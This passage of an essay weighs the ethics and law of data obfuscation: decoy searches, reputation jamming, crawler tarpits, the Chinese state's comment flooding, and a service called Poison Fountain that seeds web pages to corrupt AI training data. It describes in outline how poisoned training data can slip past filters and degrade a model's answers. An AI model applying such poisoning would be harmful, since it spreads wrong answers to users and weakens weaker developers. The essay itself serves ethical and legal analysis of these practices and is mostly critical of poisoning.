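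The objection about shared data is harder to answer. Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that polluting a dataset is wrong only if there is an ethical reason to keep it accurate, and that a company doesn't create such a reason just by collecting the data. A public health database is different, because false entries could reduce its benefit to everyone. Anyone who adds noise to it has to justify doing so, though it still matters how much privacy people are asked to give up. Chilson imagines an entire ethnic group falsifying its census forms. Officials would then plan services from wrong numbers, and the group itself could lose out.

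Brunton and Nissenbaum's answers amount to five conditions:

1. The aim is legitimate.
2. The noise is proportionate, so that it might foil a profile but not disable a search engine.
3. No less harmful method would work as well.
4. People who don't use the method are no worse off, or can freely use it too.
5. The data it spoils does not serve a public need that outweighs what the noise protects.

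They find noise easiest to justify when it spoils only the user's own data, harder when it affects other people's data, and hardest when it stops a system from working.

### Four cases

| Case | What the noise spoils | Who else might pay |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy searches | The user's own search log | Researchers who study search statistics |
| Jamming one's own reputation | Public information about one person | Voters, employers, patients |
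| A tarpit on one's own site | Automated copies of that site | Archives and researchers whose crawlers it catches |
| A service meant to damage all AI models | Training data that many developers share | Everyone who relies on the models or the data |

Decoy searches come closest to meeting all five conditions. Decoys taken from news feeds would distort the search counts that health researchers have used to track flu, but too few people run such tools for this to matter much. AdNauseam's automatic clicks are harder to justify because they can cost advertisers money, as the 2021 test showed. An advertiser that pays for each click, such as a local bakery, may not know how the ad network tracks people.

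Whether people are justified in jamming their own reputation depends on how much it would harm others if the information became hard to find, a danger Bishop and colleagues asked about. A woman who faces thousands of vague insults can add more with little harm to anyone else, but a surgeon who buries true reports of botched operations endangers future patients.

If a site's owner uses robots.txt to warn crawlers away, her tarpit catches only those that ignore the warning. Meaningless text also misleads hardly anyone, and Cloudflare's tarpit uses true facts. The owner has a weaker case if she gives no warning or if her tarpit also catches crawlers that serve the public, such as those used by archives. Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in Techdirt that crawlers are also used to investigate discrimination and to support accessibility tools for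 disabled people.

A service like Poison Fountain fails most of the conditions. Protecting humanity from dangerous machines is a legitimate aim, and would justify a great deal if the service could achieve it. But the service can damage an AI model only by making it worse for the people who use it. It therefore works by harming others, whereas any harm from decoy searches is an unwanted side effect. A programmer might copy a subtle error into working software, or a patient might get the wrong dose from a chatbot.

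The company might hardly notice the effects of poisoned training data. Suppose its chatbot answers 100 million questions a day, and the poison makes one more answer in 100,000 wrong. Average test scores would barely change, but 1,000 more people a day would get a wrong answer. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage".

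Poisoned data also threatens some developers more than others. A large company can license clean data or pay for better filters, while a university group may have only a public web crawl and published filters, which can miss most of the poison. This kind of flood could widen the lead of the largest AI companies, so Rawls's principle, which Brunton and Nissenbaum use to defend the weak, counts against it.

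These harms arise only if the poison works. If filters remove it or true data outweighs it, users avoid them, but the service also fails to reduce the danger its makers fear.

### Is data poisoning civil disobedience?

*In the face of rampant AI* (Stuff, 2026), by three researchers at Monash University, compares data poisoning with Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in segregated Alabama, and with workers breaking farm machinery or putting salt in hotel sugar bowls. The researchers argue that philosophers have long accepted that people may break the law when it permits practices that cause serious injustice. If AI companies, with the state's approval, violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work, poisoning the companies' data might be justified on the same grounds.

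The researchers quote Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices of a constitutional system", but hidden poisoning doesn't fit his definition. In *A Theory of Justice*, civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who commit it accept the legal consequences, which shows their fellow citizens that they respect the law in general. Parks acted in front of the other passengers, and police arrested her. Poison Fountain's makers are anonymous, and human visitors to participating sites don't see the false pages. The makers can't easily be more open, because developers could filter out any poison the makers identified.

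Secret lawbreaking can still be right. People who sheltered runaway slaves in the United States broke the law in secret, and few would condemn them now. But they directly protected the people they hid, while someone who poisons training data relies on a long and uncertain chain of effects. Poisoning is closer to putting salt in the sugar bowls than to Parks's protest. That comparison is less flattering, because the salt spoils a guest's coffee when the target is the employer.

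A site owner who runs a tarpit under her own name and explains why would meet the requirement of openness. But she may not be breaking any law, in which case her tarpit is ordinary protest.

The Monash researchers acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that poisoning is resistance at all. Tools such as Glaze protect only creators who know about and use them, and AI companies can adapt. AI tools also keep improving regardless, which is what threatens creative workers. Wilkowski reasons that an effective attack would have to make AI useless for at least some of its most critical purposes. But those are also the purposes for which wrong answers would harm people most.

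### Flooding by the strong

Brunton and Nissenbaum acknowledge that powerful actors also use noise, but argue that anyone with wealth, lawyers and force usually has better methods. Chilson objects that the powerful may have more use for noise, because more people are watching them. An elevator camera records everyone, for example, but the footage matters more if it shows Jay-Z. Most people already get much of their privacy from obscurity.

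China's government uses flooding even though it has better methods. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, the political scientist Margaret Roberts explains that when a government visibly blocks something, people learn that it has something to hide. After China blocked Instagram, many people who had never evaded the censors began to do so. Flooding is less obvious, because people or bots fill social media with posts that distract from current events. Roberts argues that internet users are mostly impatient, so making some information slightly easier to reach can have a big effect on what they read.

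*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimates that the government posts about 448 million comments a year as if they were the opinions of ordinary people. The researchers extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people. They used these posts to identify others and to extrapolate in stages to the whole country.

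Most of the posts cheered for China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. Almost none argued with the government's critics, although journalists and most scholars had believed that such posts did. The researchers concluded that the posts were meant to distract people from subjects that might lead to protests.

The content of the posts is better established than their number. The emails cover about 21 months, so scaling up the known posts by population alone would give roughly 70 million a year, and the higher estimate depends heavily on the other steps in the extrapolation. Even 70 million a year would be nearly 200,000 a day, far more than most protest movements could answer.

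Flooding seems to help the weak mainly when they add noise to their own records. A person can hide an interest among decoy searches without a large organization, as long as the decoys are convincing. Drowning out a public conversation takes many messages, and governments can pay for more of them than their critics can.

The futurist David Brin, whom Selinger quotes, expects elites to benefit most from any concealment method, while everyone else is left with an unreliable internet. Selinger replies that programmers can build free tools for ordinary people. This is a good answer for decoy searches, but free tools for writing false posts would help governments too. In Jotwell, Burkert doubts that obfuscation can shift the balance of power much and suggests that such complex methods may even widen the gap.

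### The law

No court appears to have ruled on defensive data poisoning by late 2026, so lawyers must reason from laws about other conduct. The main US statute on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. Someone who puts a false page on her own site has not accessed an AI company's computers, because the company's crawler requested the page from hers. But the Act also prohibits knowingly transmitting information and thereby intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorization, and it counts impaired data as damage. Prosecutors might try to apply this provision to a service whose makers announce that they want to inflict damage. They would have a weaker case against someone whose tarpit only wastes a crawler's time.

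A legal scholar argues in Lawfare that manipulating an AI system can be a computer crime, although some manipulation may be protected speech or security research. The Monash researchers think criminal penalties might apply in the United States or Britain. They also point out that the European Union's AI Act puts its obligations on developers, who must take measures to prevent and detect poisoning.

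Contract law matters mostly for people who use a company's service. Automated queries may breach a search engine's terms, and interfering with a model would probably breach an AI company's terms. A website owner who has never signed up for the service usually hasn't agreed to its terms.

People generally can't sue for defamation over statements they asked for, but if a jammer invents accomplices, anyone she names could sue her. She might also struggle to prove that someone else's later lie harmed her reputation, because she had already spread so many false claims about herself.

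Owners' rights against crawlers are also unsettled. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) interprets *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* as allowing people to scrape public data while affirming a platform's right to block automated access that its terms forbid. Suing for trespass is difficult. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that California requires proof of injury to the computer itself, so lost revenue is not enough to support a claim.

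Google sued SerpApi, a company that copies and sells Google's search results, under a copyright law against bypassing digital locks. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), a federal judge permanently dismissed the claim over ordinary results in July and the rest of the suit in November. *Google Lost Its Scraping Case* (Manic, 2026) points out that the reasoning affects other websites too, because the judge ruled that barriers protecting advertising revenue are not copyright protection. However, Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that a judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi. The technology writer Mike Masnick says that suit relies on the same copyright law.

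If owners can't enforce a refusal in court, they have a stronger moral case for defending themselves, but that doesn't make every defense legal.

### Alternatives to flooding

Blocking a crawler misleads nobody, so under the third condition an owner should normally try it first. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu and Savage (2024) studied 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many lacked the technical knowledge or the control over their websites to use them. An intermediary such as Cloudflare can actively block crawlers, which gives stronger protection than robots.txt but also has limits.

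A proposed internet standard would let bots prove their identity cryptographically, which would make blocking more reliable. Noble warns that sites could then admit only approved bots and charge them for access, shutting out researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay. Blocking can therefore harm some of the same people as flooding, although it doesn't give them false data.

Licensing pays for accurate data, but the money goes to whoever controls access. Masnick notes that Reddit has a data deal with Google even though its users hold the copyright in their posts. A single illustrator has little bargaining power, because one person's pictures hardly affect a large model. Thousands who withheld their work together would have more, and music-rights societies already license songs for many composers. But such a group would need a way to block crawlers that ignored its refusal, and competition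 law may restrict independent businesses from setting prices together.

Legislation could protect people who have no website and no group to bargain for them. EU copyright law already lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining in a machine-readable form. Selinger, who shares Brunton and Nissenbaum's grievance, wants people to consider legal reforms, such as "a right not to be computed", and other ways of staying obscure before they pollute data. Brunton and Nissenbaum also expect the law to settle these questions eventually, but they don't think people under surveillance now should have to wait.

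Owners would also need evidence of violations to enforce their legal rights, and a few decoys could help provide it. As in Cloudflare's labyrinth, an owner could put harmless invented pages where only a crawler that ignored her refusal would find them, so any visit would reveal a violation.
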